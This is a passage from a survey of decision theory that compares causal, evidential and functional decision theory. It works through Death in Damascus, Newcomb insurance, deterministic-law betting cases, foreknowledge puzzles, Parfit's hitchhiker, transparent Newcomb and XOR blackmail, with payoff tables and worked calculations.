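Ahmed's objection depends on the third row. Schwarz argues that CDT does not recommend indecision there, because an undecided man is certain to die and any definite choice looks better to him. But no definite choice is stable either. If the man expects to buy the coin, he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so he could get the same chance of survival without paying. Schwarz suggests that CDT either gives no advice here or needs a further rule for ranking unstable options, which would rank buying the coin first.

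In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu doubts that Death could be in this position. If Death simulated the man's reasoning, the simulation would end in the same tie, so it would not show which city he chose. This is a problem for some kinds of predictor. But habits that the man doesn't notice might break the tie, and Death could know about them.

Lu also compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of shots. The kicker has a gadget that randomizes the direction of the shot but leaves a small scar. If the goalkeeper watches the kicker's muscles until the last moment, the gadget prevents him from predicting the shot, and CDT recommends using it. If the goalkeeper instead chooses a side when the kicker walks onto the pitch and then closes his eyes, the gadget has no effect on what he does. Lu thinks the kicker should not use it in this case, and suspects that people who would buy the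 merchant's coin are imagining the first goalkeeper. Someone who accepts Ahmed's argument could reply that the gadget is worth a scar in both cases, if the second goalkeeper also saves 99% of shots taken without it.

### Newcomb insurance

Ahmed's other case concerns a pair of choices. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and nothing otherwise. After choosing, but before the opaque box is opened, the agent must bet on the forecast. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The total payoffs are:

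| | Forecast one-boxing | Forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

Suppose the predictor is right 80% of the time. Once the agent has chosen its boxes, it should bet that the predictor was right, since that bet is worth 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 75 = $5 on average. A causal agent that foresees this takes one box if it thinks the predictor more likely forecast one-boxing, and both boxes if it thinks the predictor more likely forecast two-boxing.

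Either way, another pair of choices would have paid $50 more whatever the forecast was. One-boxing and betting "right" is worse in both columns than two-boxing and betting "wrong", and two-boxing and betting "right" is likewise worse than one-boxing and betting "wrong". Two-boxers criticize one-boxers for choosing an act when they know another would have paid more. Ahmed argues that two-boxers cannot rely on this criticism if their own theory leads to a pair of acts with the same defect.

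EDT also leads to such a pair, since it recommends one-boxing and betting "right". With this predictor, people who do that average $85, while people who two-box and bet "wrong" average $15. So the case challenges the principle behind two-boxing, rather than showing that causal agents lose money by taking the worse pair.

### Single choices and sequences

Causal theorists usually reply that the principle applies only to what an agent can choose now. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common view is that we should compare an option with its alternatives only if the agent can adopt any of them at will. Nobody can carry out a whole sequence of choices at once, so a sequence is rational if each choice in it is.

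In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz suggests treating an agent's future acts like someone else's. Two prisoners who both confess would have done better if both had stayed silent, but neither could bring that about alone. Likewise, an agent choosing its boxes cannot also choose its later bet.

The comparison is imperfect because the prisoners want different things, whereas the agent wants the same money at both stages and in between learns only what it has done. Schwarz admits it is surprising that CDT's advice depends on whether the agent makes both choices at once. He thinks the advice should depend on this, because the agent controls both choices only if it makes them together. That explains the advice, but an agent that can foresee its own bet may still wonder why it should be unable to carry out the better plan.

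This problem may not be specific to CDT. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that every theory that satisfies two attractive postulates has a similar problem under the assumptions that make CDT and EDT inconsistent over time.

### Could anyone run the insurance game?

Neal argues that only a predictor who simulates people's thoughts could run it. Suppose a participant uses CDT to choose a whole plan in advance. He rules out both plans that include betting "right", because each does worse than another plan. If $p$ is his credence that the predictor forecast one-boxing, taking one box and betting "wrong" is worth $75, and taking both and betting "wrong" is worth $200p - 25$. These are equal at $p = 1/2$, and whichever plan he leans towards, the other looks better.

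Neal imagines that the participant has a button for changing his current choice, which becomes final when a hidden timer stops. He keeps pressing the button, so his choice depends on exactly when the timer stops. If he takes one box with probability $q$, independently of the forecast, the predictor's accuracy is

$$r = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

At $p = 1/2$, the predictor's accuracy is 1/2 whatever $q$ is. But the game requires an accuracy above 3/4, since betting "right" would not be worthwhile otherwise. A predictor who sorts people into categories could not reach that accuracy for such participants. In Neal's view, forbidding them to randomize amounts to forbidding them to use CDT.

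The argument is weaker for a participant who foresees that he will bet "right", because he can settle on one box or two based on his first impression of the forecast. Neal doubts that this would survive reflection, since the first impression may have little basis.

If the predictor does simulate people, CDT's advice changes. Suppose the participant thinks he is equally likely to be the original or the copy, cares only about the original's winnings, and is sure that the other will take one box and bet "right". His options then have these average payoffs:

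| | If he is the original | If he is the copy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | $125 | $125 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $125 | $100 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | −$75 | −$25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$75 | $50 |

One-boxing and betting "right" is therefore stable. Neal finds that no other definite plan is stable or could be worth more than $125. CDT then agrees with EDT, and the agent has no reason to change its mind before the bet. Neal questions whether a simulation could be accurate enough, because tiny errors might change the outcome of such unstable reasoning.

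He suggests investigating whether the Adversarial Offer is also impossible without simulation. Even if it is, simulation would not resolve that case in the same way. A buyer who was sure that both he and his copy would buy nothing could still gain by buying a box. He would make $2 if he were the original and change nothing if he were the copy, for an average gain of $1.

### A stable choice that loses money

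In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow gives a case in which further deliberation does not help the agent. Schwarz describes a version with three boxes, A, B and C. The agent takes one and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next, with A following C. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box it expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the one after that, and a bill for $100 in the one before.

Suppose the agent has taken A. If the predictor expected it to keep A, then B contains $100, so swapping yields $40 and keeping A yields nothing. If the predictor expected it to swap, A contains the bill and B is empty, so swapping costs $60 and keeping A costs $100. Swapping is $40 better in both cases, so a causal agent prefers it even when it expects to swap. It therefore swaps and loses $60, while an evidential agent keeps its box and loses nothing.

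Gallow accepts that such behaviour leads to poverty in the long run but urges caution about drawing conclusions from this. Schwarz compares the case to Newcomb's problem. The causal agent holds a box with a bill in it and reduces its loss by swapping, while the evidential agent holds an empty box and turns down a profit of $40. Schwarz seems right about the swap itself, and this makes the case less damaging than the Adversarial Offer, in which the buyer could have kept his money whatever the seller had predicted.

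### Losing money with a true model

The agents in these cases need not be wrong about what causes what. The buyer in the Adversarial Offer knows how the seller filled the boxes and how often her predictions are right. A different buyer might wrongly believe that she puts $3 in one box at random. He would value each box at $1.50, buy one, and also lose an average of 25 cents per purchase. But after 40 purchases, he would have found money about 10 times instead of the 20 he expected. This is evidence against his model, and once he corrected it, he could see why he had been losing.

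The causal buyer expected to find money in a quarter of the boxes he bought, so the same record gives him nothing to correct. Computing his average more exactly would not help, because every set of credences makes at least one box look worth buying. A simple learner that estimated the value of each act only from the results of taking it would do better, since it would find that buying loses money.

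So the fault lies in the weights or in when the agent acts on them, not in averaging over world models as such. EDT avoids the loss by using different weights for each act. But the loss does not prove that EDT is correct, because an agent that judges acts by their worst distribution also declines the offer and still two-boxes. Schwarz's requirement that a choice be stable also rules out buying a box but allows two-boxing. Neither change prevents the $60 swap if the agent is sure that the predictor foresaw its final box, because swapping is then better on every hypothesis the agent takes seriously. To refuse the swap, the agent would have to give up the kind of dominance reasoning that supports two-boxing.

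## World models with deterministic laws or known futures

A causal agent compares its acts while holding fixed whatever it cannot influence, which surely includes the distant past and the laws of nature. If the laws are deterministic, they and the past together determine what the agent will do. A world model that includes both is therefore consistent with only one of the agent's acts. *Decision-making under determinism* points out that facts each outside an agent's control can jointly imply a fact about its choice.

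If the laws are deterministic, the agent could have acted differently only if the past or the laws had been different. On David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, the actual laws are broken. If someone did not press a button, the nearest worlds in which they did press it match ours until shortly before the press. Then a "small miracle" occurs, such as the firing of a neuron that the actual laws would not have allowed, and everything afterwards follows those laws. This causes no problems in ordinary decisions, because the agent doesn't care whether a neuron broke a law. Arif Ahmed constructed two cases in which the violation matters.

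### Betting on the Past

In *Causal Decision Theory is False* (2010), Ahmed imagines that Suzie, who is certain of determinism, must choose between two bets on a proposition P. She takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she now lowers her hand.

| | P is true | P is false |
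|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise hand) | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 (lower hand) | $1 | −$10 |

If $p$ is her credence in P, CDT gives

$$EU(\text{Bet 1}) = 10p - (1 - p) = 11p - 1$$

$$EU(\text{Bet 2}) = p - 10(1 - p) = 11p - 10$$

Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever $p$ is. But Suzie knows before she chooses that she will lose $1 if she raises her hand, because then the past did not determine that she would lower it, and P is false. She also knows that she will win $1 if she lowers her hand, because then P is true.

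CDT uses the same $p$ for both bets because P is about the remote past and the *actual* laws. If P is true, it is also true in the nearest world in which Suzie raises her hand, because the remote past is the same there. In that world, a small miracle makes her raise her hand, and she wins $10. CDT counts this $10 in favour of Bet 1, although she is certain that she will never collect it.

### Betting on the Laws

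In the second case, the agent is unsure of the laws themselves. It has credence 0.9 in a deterministic theory L and must either assert L or deny it. A true statement is worth 1 and a false one 0, and nothing else matters. The choice neither affects whether L is true nor provides evidence about it.

Asserting L seems obviously right, but small miracles change the calculation. If L is true and the agent is going to assert it, then the nearest world in which it denies L has the same past and a different act. That world must violate L, so the denial would be true. By the same reasoning, if L is true and the agent is going to deny it, then an assertion would have been false. If we assume that a false theory would not have become true had the agent spoken differently, the payoffs are:

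| | L is true, agent will assert it | L is true, agent will deny it | L is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assert L | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deny L | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Denying L is never worse, and it is better by 0.1 on average. CDT therefore recommends denying a theory the agent is 90% sure is true.

### Why two-boxers might object to this advice

The argument against CDT has three premises:

1. Decision theory should advise agents even if the past and the laws determine what they do.
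2. CDT recommends Bet 1 in the first case and denying L in the second.
3. The right choices are Bet 2 and asserting L.

Ahmed bases the first premise on *soft determinism*, the view that an act can be both free and determined. He uses Gibbard and Harper's formula for the second, but says that any theory that deserves to be called causal would give the same verdict about Suzie.

The third premise is the one that two-boxers might be expected to resist. They already accept that an act can be rational when it is bad news, and a friend who knew whether P was true would tell Suzie that Bet 1 paid more. But nobody in Suzie's position wins Bet 1, whereas some people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem leave with $1,001,000 if the predictor is only 99% accurate. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment, who favours two-boxing in some versions of Newcomb's problem, compares Bet 1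 to betting that one is not taking that very bet.

Betting on the Laws is harder for two-boxers to dismiss. They hold that an agent should not let its choice change its estimate of things it cannot influence. An agent who follows this advice seems to have every reason, when the stakes are equal, to bet on the more probable of two propositions it cannot influence. In *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* (2013), Ahmed argues that in this case CDT violates the principles that motivated it.

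Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that the conflict does not depend on the details of Lewis's theory. He pairs Betting on the Laws with a version of Newcomb's problem. The agent asserts a deterministic theory $D$ by raising its hand. Let $H$ be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with $D$, implies that the agent raises its hand now. In the Newcomb version, the agent greatly wants $H$ to be true and slightly prefers not to raise its hand. Since the agent cannot influence the state of the world in 1900, the dominance argument for two-boxing recommends not raising its hand.

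Let $P_R$ and $P_N$ be the agent's probabilities on the supposition that it raises its hand and that it does not. Then

$$P_R(D) \le P_R(H) \le P_N(H) \le P_N(\text{not } D)$$

The first step holds because, if $D$ is true and the agent raises its hand, $H$ must be true. The second must hold if the theory is to recommend two-boxing however much the agent cares about $H$. The third holds because, if $H$ is true and the agent does not raise its hand, $D$ must be false. Asserting $D$ is worth $P_R(D)$ and denying it is worth $P_N(\text{not } D)$, so asserting is never better. Therefore, no theory that evaluates acts by supposing them in a single way can recommend both two-boxing in this case and betting on the laws. This result applies to every version of CDT described so far that keeps the same method of supposing in both problems.

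### Leaving out combinations that would break the laws

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, keep Lewis's formula but change which hypotheses count for each act. Their *Selective Causal Decision Theory* has three steps. The agent first identifies every combination of an act and a dependency hypothesis that would violate the actual laws. For each act, it drops the hypotheses that cannot lawfully go with that act and scales up its credences in the rest. It then averages as before:

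$$EU(A) = \sum_K \mathrm{Cr}(K \mid K \text{ can lawfully go with } A)\, U(A \wedge K)$$

For Bet 1, this removes P, because P determines that Suzie takes Bet 2. For Bet 2, it removes the hypothesis that P is false. With Ahmed's payoffs,

$$EU(\text{Bet 1}) = 1 \times (-1) = -1 \qquad\qquad EU(\text{Bet 2}) = 1 \times 1 = 1$$

so she should take Bet 2. The rule resembles EDT, but Sandgren and Williamson deny that it treats acts as evidence. They exclude the $10 because it is futile to try to win it, not because taking Bet 1 would be bad news.

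The rule also recommends two-boxing in the usual Newcomb problem. Even an agent who believes in determinism does not know which combinations of choice and box contents the laws exclude, so all four stay in the table and two-boxing is better by $1,000. If the agent knows that the laws guarantee a correct prediction, only two combinations remain, and one-boxing is better by $999,000.

An agent who is 99% sure that P determines Bet 2 and that its falsehood determines Bet 1 falls between these cases. If only certainty justifies leaving a combination out, all four must be included again, and Bet 1 is again better by $9, even though it will almost always lose. Sandgren and Williamson consider requiring high credence or knowledge instead, but do not choose between them. This gap is important because real agents are never certain of the laws.

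James Joyce and Jordan Howard Sobel have argued instead that such cases are not genuine decisions, so CDT cannot give bad advice about them. On Joyce's version, agents can still face genuine decisions if determinism is true, provided that the payoffs do not depend on facts that determine the choice. Sandgren and Williamson reply with a case in which P determines Act 2, while Q and R both determine Act 1:

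| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 0 | −100 | 200 |
| Act 2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

They think someone almost certain of Q should choose Act 2 and someone almost certain of R should choose Act 1. Under selective CDT, these are the right choices, since Act 2 is worth 100 to both people, while Act 1 is worth about −100 to the first and about 200 to the second. If there were no decision to make, there would be no advice to give either person.

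Kment finds a different weakness. Suppose a coin tossed yesterday had a 40% chance of heads. Raising a hand wins $1 if P is true *or* the coin landed heads, and lowering it wins $1 if P is true *and* the coin landed tails. The laws allow both winning and losing with either act, so on Kment's reading the rule excludes nothing. It then recommends raising the hand, which by its calculation is worth 40 cents more. But P is certain to be false if someone raises their hand, so they win only 40% of the time, whereas someone who lowers it wins 60% of the time. The rule would get this right if each hypothesis also had to specify whether P is true, but Sandgren and Williamson's hypotheses include only what is needed to say how outcomes depend on acts.

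### Assuming that the act is possible

Kment's own proposal is that an agent should evaluate each act on the assumption that the act is compatible with all the facts its decision does not affect, including the past and the laws. If $\Diamond A$ is this assumption and the $b$ are the possible combinations of unaffected facts, then

$$EU(A) = \sum_b \mathrm{Cr}(b \mid \Diamond A)\, U(A \wedge b)$$

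For Suzie, Bet 1 is possible only if P is false and Bet 2 only if P is true, so their values are again −1 and 1. The same rule handles Betting on the Laws, where the value of asserting L is the agent's credence in L given that asserting L is possible. If conditioning on that possibility doesn't change the agent's credence in L, asserting L has a value of 0.9 and denying it has a value of 0.1.

It can also recommend betting against a theory the agent thinks is probably true. In one of Kment's examples, there are three possibilities:

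- L is true and the agent is determined to deny it (60%).
- L is true and the agent is determined to assert it (10%).
- L is false and the agent's choice is not determined (30%).

Asserting L is possible only in the last two cases, where L has a probability of 0.1/0.4 = 1/4. Denying L is possible only in the first and third, where L is false with a probability of 0.3/0.9 = 1/3. The agent should therefore deny L despite being 70% confident that L is true. Kment finds this verdict plausible on reflection, but it is close to the result that made Betting on the Laws an objection to CDT.

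Kment shows that the rule is a mixture of EDT and CDT. It agrees with EDT for an agent certain that unaffected facts determine its choice, and with CDT for an agent certain that they do not. In Newcomb's problem, the first agent should take one box, even if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, and the second should take both.

Agents who are unsure should weight the two answers. Suppose an agent thinks itself equally likely to choose either way, has a credence of $d$ in determinism, and expects the predictor to be right 99% of the time in any case. One-boxing is better by $979,000 if the choice is determined and worse by $1,000 if it is not. Given that one-boxing is possible, the probability that the choice is determined is

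$$\frac{d/2}{1 - d/2} = \frac{d}{2 - d}$$

One-boxing is better if this is above 1/980, which requires a $d$ of only about 0.2%. Few people can be that sure determinism is false, so Kment's rule allows two-boxing in principle but will rarely recommend it.

The advice also changes abruptly. An agent who is certain that the past and the laws give one of its acts a 99.99% chance should two-box, but an agent who is certain that they determine its act should one-box. Kment answers that the agent's credence in a full box, given that one-boxing is possible, also jumps, for example from 0.5 to 0.99. This explains the change, but someone who doubts that such a small difference in the laws should matter will also doubt that agents should use this conditional credence.

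### Blaming the theory of counterfactuals

Other causal theorists keep the decision rule and change what it assumes would have happened. Cian Dorr holds that if someone had acted differently, the laws would have been the same and the past slightly different. On this view, P would have been false if Suzie had raised her hand, so CDT recommends Bet 2. It also recommends asserting L, because L would have been true either way. CDT still recommends two-boxing in the ordinary predictor problem if the differences in the past would have been too small to change the prediction. Elga notes that it does not in his special version, where the agent cares about the exact state of the world in 1900.

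Kment shows that the same difficulty arises when the roles of the past and the laws are reversed. In this case, the bet is on whether the state the world was *actually* in yesterday, combined with whatever laws hold, implies that the agent does not raise its hand. If the laws would have been the same whatever the agent did, then the truth value of this proposition would have been the same too. With Suzie's payoffs, CDT then recommends the losing bet again.

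In their later paper *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Sandgren and Williamson attribute CDT's trouble with deterministic laws to the standard theory of counterfactuals. One of their two remedies is to allow impossible worlds, in which the agent acts differently even though the past and the laws are as they actually are. L would then be true whatever the agent did, so asserting it is worth 0.9. CDT still recommends two-boxing, because the contents of the box would also be the same. But P would be true or false regardless of what Suzie did, which makes Bet 1 better again. Kment points out that this remedy must be combined with the selective rule to get both of Ahmed's cases right.

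In *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, Gallow (2022) also defends the natural thought that neither the laws nor the initial state of the universe would have been different if someone had acted differently. According to Elga, Adam Bales has some sympathy with the opposite view, that people do influence the laws. This is less strange than it sounds if laws are only the best summary of everything that happens, which includes people's acts. On this view, Betting on the Laws could no longer assume that the agent's choice makes no difference to L.

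### News from the future

An agent might also know the result of an act in advance from a source of information about the future, such as a crystal ball. Lewis's formula does not handle this case well because it was designed for agents whose credences follow the chances. His *Principal Principle* requires an agent who knows that a coin is fair to have a credence of 1/2 in heads, unless the agent has what Lewis called inadmissible evidence, which includes reports from the future. Someone who learns from a reliable crystal ball that the coin will land tails should be confident of tails, even though the chance is still 1/2.

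The agent then has two probabilities for the same result, and its decision depends on which it uses. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow discusses a bet that gains $100 if a fair coin lands heads and loses $50 if it lands tails. An oracle has announced that it will land tails. If the agent uses the chances to calculate the bet's expected value, the result is $25 and CDT recommends betting, although the agent knows it will lose. Jack Spencer concludes that the chance of tails cannot be 1/2 if the agent has this knowledge. Gallow instead keeps the chance at 1/2 and changes the calculation. The bet has no influence on the coin, so the agent should suppose that the coin would land the same way whether or not the agent bets. The expected value is then −$50.

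### Price's proposal

Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, argues that supernatural evidence exposes a conflict within Lewis's own views. In his example, God offers the agent a free bet on a fair coin, which pays $100 for a correct bet on heads or $50 for a correct bet on tails. Satan truthfully adds that when the agent bets, the coin lands tails about 99% of the time. The expected value is $50 for heads and $25 for tails if the agent uses the coin's chances, but $1 for heads and $49.50 for tails if the agent uses Satan's evidence.

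If the agent must bet, Lewis's view of inadmissible evidence favours betting on tails. But if the agent may also decline, Satan's information is conditional on an act, and Lewis's formula excludes such information from the weights. With credences of 1/2, the formula recommends betting on heads. Price finds it implausible that the option of refusing free money should change which way the agent bets.

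A causal theorist can answer part of this by including the agent's credence $c$ that it will bet. If the coin lands heads half the time when the agent declines, the agent's credence in heads is $0.5 - 0.49c$. Tails is the better bet once $c$ is above about 0.34, and an agent offered free money should have a much higher credence that it will accept.

The answer does not extend to Price's next case. An opaque box will contain $1,000,000 if a fair coin lands tails at midnight, and a transparent box holds $1,000. Satan reports that the coin lands tails for 99% of people who take one box and heads for 99% of people who take both. If the choice does not influence the coin, CDT recommends two-boxing, as in the original problem.

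Price instead proposes changing the account of causation. Lewis thought that something is a chance partly because of its role in guiding credence. Price suggests that causation likewise guides the conditional credences that agents use in deciding. On this proposal, B depends causally on A if an expert adviser, taking the agent's point of view, would treat bringing about A as changing the probability of B. The agent's choice then causes the money to be in the box, so CDT and EDT both recommend one-boxing. Smoking doesn't cause anyone to have a gene, because Price accepts a form of the tickle defence on which a rational smoker's own choice isn't evidence about the gene.

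Someone may prefer a concept of causation on which the choice has no influence on the box. Price allows this, but argues that the rational agent should then follow the evidence rather than the causes. Two-boxers will see this as assuming EDT's answer. But Lewis himself let evidence override chance, so they need to explain why evidence should not also override causation.

### Foreknowledge as an old problem

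Gallow's explanation is that evidence can change what an agent should believe about something without giving the agent any control over it. Suppose Santa has put a toy in one of two presents, one for the agent and one for its sister, and coal in the other. An oracle announces that the present on which the agent puts a sticker contains the toy. Putting the sticker on its own present is good news for the agent, because it means the toy is in there, but it doesn't move the toy. By Price's definition, placing the sticker would count as a cause of what Santa did earlier. Gallow thinks CDT is right to be indifferent about where the sticker goes, for the same reason that it recommends two-boxing. Anyone who could see inside the presents would think it a waste to pay $90 to put the sticker on one rather than the other.

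Bales's Pauper's Problem is less straightforward, because the agent does influence what the oracle has foreseen. A pauper must go into battle tomorrow and can spend his life savings on armour. His chance of surviving is 90% with it and 10% without it, and an oracle has told him that he will survive. In Gallow's version, surviving is worth 10, and keeping the savings adds 1. If the pauper is going to buy the armour, he should think that going without it would probably have killed him. If he is going to go without it, he should think that he will survive anyway. Let $c$ be his credence that he will buy it. Then

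$$EU(\text{buy}) = 10c + 9(1 - c) = 9 + c$$

$$EU(\text{don't buy}) = 2c + 11(1 - c) = 11 - 9c$$

He should buy the armour if $c$ is above 1/5 and keep his money if it is below. Whichever choice he expects to make looks best. Under EDT, he should keep the money, since he is sure to survive either way.

Gallow regards this dependence on the agent's own expectations as a defect in CDT, but one unrelated to foreknowledge, since it also arises with ordinary predictors. Under the graded rule that he and David Barnett proposed for Death in Damascus, the pauper should buy the armour, because buying is better by 8 if he is going to buy, while not buying is better by only 2 if he is not.

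Reuben Stern has proposed a rule that holds the foretold event fixed while the agent supposes each act. This rule supports the argument that the pauper should save his money because he will survive whatever he does. Gallow objects that knowing something will happen is different from knowing that it will happen *whatever one does*. Suppose an agent can take either $1 or $100, and an oracle says that the agent will be $100 richer in ten minutes. If the agent holds this fixed, taking $1 looks as good as taking $100, because it expects to end up $100 richer either way.

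## Predictors that respond to a policy

An agent can evaluate an act at the moment of choice, or it can evaluate a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation it might meet, before anyone has predicted its behaviour. An agent's policy can influence the prediction if the agent adopts it before meeting the predictor, but someone already facing Newcomb's boxes can no longer influence it. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a causal agent can therefore value a policy of one-boxing at $990,000 and a policy of two-boxing at $11,000, although it does not assign these values to the acts themselves.

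### Binding oneself before the prediction

Suppose someone offers a causal agent a binding commitment to one-box before the predictor examines it. The commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box with 99% probability, so the agent would pay up to $979,000 for it. Once the predictor has filled the box or left it empty, the same commitment can only cost the agent $1,000, so the agent would refuse it even if it were free.

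*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares this with a pledge not to smoke in the gene case. A causal agent would refuse that pledge no matter how early it was offered, because pledging would not change the agent's genes. So CDT treats the two problems differently if the agent can commit early enough, even though it analyzes them the same way at the time of choice.

A causal agent that could rewrite its own decision procedure would do so, but only for predictions made after the rewrite. Suppose the agent rewrites itself on Tuesday. One predictor scanned it on Monday, another will scan it on Wednesday, and the agent will face both pairs of boxes on Thursday. It would program itself to take both of the first predictor's boxes but only the opaque box from the second, because nothing it does on Tuesday can influence Monday's scan. The first predictor's opaque box will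 be empty if that predictor foresaw this.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a theory can be correct if it advises agents to stop using it as soon as possible. Some causal theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that a rational agent's plans can be inconsistent over time in this way. At each moment, the agent still does what has the best effects from then on.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

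In a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift to the city if the agent will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can't enforce the promise, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

Once the agent is safe in the city, paying costs $1,000 and brings nothing in return. CDT therefore recommends refusing, and so does EDT, since the agent already knows that it has survived. An agent that can foresee this cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave it in the desert. If she judges honest and dishonest promises equally well, the average losses are

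$$\text{payers: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 10{,}990$$

$$\text{refusers: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$$

A causal agent still in the desert would sign an enforceable contract to pay later. Without one, it cannot make itself pay just by seeing beforehand that paying is the better policy.

### Transparent Newcomb

In Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if it forecasts that the agent, on seeing the million, would leave the $1,000 behind. A causal agent that sees the million takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. An evidential agent does the same, because its choice is no longer evidence about what is in the box.

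Such agents rarely see the million. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, they win $11,000 on average. If they could bind themselves in advance to take one box when it is full, and both when it is empty, they would win

$$0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 990{,}010$$

The predictor has to forecast how the agent would respond to a full box. If it just forecast which boxes the agent would take, an agent could make every forecast wrong by taking one box only when the million was missing.

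Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this problem has the same structure as the hitchhiker problem. In both, the agent receives something worth $1,000,000 if a predictor expects it to give up $1,000 afterwards. Yet many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that gratitude to the driver may explain the difference. If so, the intuition that the hitchhiker should pay is weak evidence against CDT, because a CDT agent that valued keeping its promises could also pay.

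### XOR blackmail

Evaluating policies can also favour CDT over EDT. An agent hears a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. A perfect predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends a letter demanding $1,000 if exactly one of these is true:

- there are no termites, and the agent will pay on receiving the letter, or
- there are termites, and the agent will refuse.

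The letter explains all this. If the chance of termites is 1%, the two policies lead to these results:

| | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if a letter comes | Letter comes; loses $1,000 | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse if a letter comes | No letter; loses nothing | Letter comes; loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

An evidential agent holding the letter pays, because it reasons that if it pays, there are no termites and it loses $1,000, but if it refuses, there are termites and it loses $1,000,000. A causal agent refuses, because it sees that paying cannot remove termites. The tickle defence does not help EDT here, because even an agent with perfect knowledge of its own motives would regard paying as good news.

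*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) presents the original version, which has higher stakes. An artificial agent that trades shares assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the predictor demands $100 million. Agents that would pay lose $100.2 million on average, while agents that would refuse lose $0.6 million.

Lewis used Newcomb's problem to argue that EDT recommends managing the news. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, accept the charge but consider the example a poor one, since other theories also recommend one-boxing there. XOR blackmail is better evidence for the charge, because the payers get nothing for their money. An evidentialist can answer that among people who have received a letter, the payers are much richer. They are, but only because the predictor sends letters to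 payers whose houses are sound and to refusers whose houses are infested.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares wanted one rule that would pay the driver and refuse the blackmailer. Under their *functional decision theory* (FDT), an agent treats its decision procedure as a mathematical function $F$, which turns what the agent knows and observes into an act. The introduction to MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange with Soares that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published, summarises the rule as choosing the output with the best effects across all instances of the agent's algorithm. In simplified notation, the value of giving output $a$ after observing $x$ is

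$$EU(a) = \sum_o P\big(o \mid do(F(x) = a)\big)\, U(o)$$

CDT applies the do-operator to the act, whereas FDT applies it to the output of the agent's decision function. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) developed the theory further, and a preprint of the paper has the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action". An FDT agent also does not condition on its observation $x$, but uses it only to identify which output it is choosing.

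The theory depends on a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call *subjunctive dependence*. Two calculators will both display 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither influences the other. If a predictor works out what $F$ will do, its forecast depends on $F$ in the same way as the agent's act does. A gene for smoking does not work out what $F$ will do, so under FDT the agent should smoke in the gene case.

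| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker, safe in the city | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Transparent Newcomb, million visible | Take both | Take both | Take one |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Death in Damascus, costly travel | Unstable | Stay | Stay |

In transparent Newcomb, an FDT agent looking at the million still compares $990,010 with $11,000, because it supposes that if $F$ recommended both boxes, the million would probably not be there. In XOR blackmail, the agent supposes that a different output would change whether the letter came but not whether there were termites.

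In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of Death in Damascus, Death is never wrong and travel costs $1,000. An FDT agent expects to die wherever it goes, so it stays to save the fare, while a causal agent that deliberates to equilibrium may flee and waste the money.

Levinstein and Soares add a third destination, Mount Olympus, where the agent could talk to the gods after dying. Dying there is worth 500, and surviving there is worth −1 because of the climb. In either city, surviving is worth 1,000 and dying 0. Wherever Death is waiting, both cities are better than Olympus, so no standard version of CDT allows the climb. But an agent that goes to a city is certain to die and get 0, while one that climbs gets 500, so FDT and EDT both recommend Olympus.

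FDT can recommend an act even when the people who perform it do worse on average than those who don't. In Joyce's version of the shooting case, hitting is worth 10, missing is worth −30 and not shooting is worth 0. The 20% of people who have a lesion miss if they shoot, and everyone else hits. Eight in ten people with the lesion shoot, but only one in ten of the others do, so two-thirds of shooters miss and shooters average about −17. On the interpretation that Levinstein and Soares work out, an FDT agent should still shoot, because the lesion affects whether people follow FDT's advice but not what that advice is. They attribute the shooters' poor results to factors outside FDT's control, which is close to the two-boxers' reply to the argument from riches.

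### Choosing a bad outcome in full view

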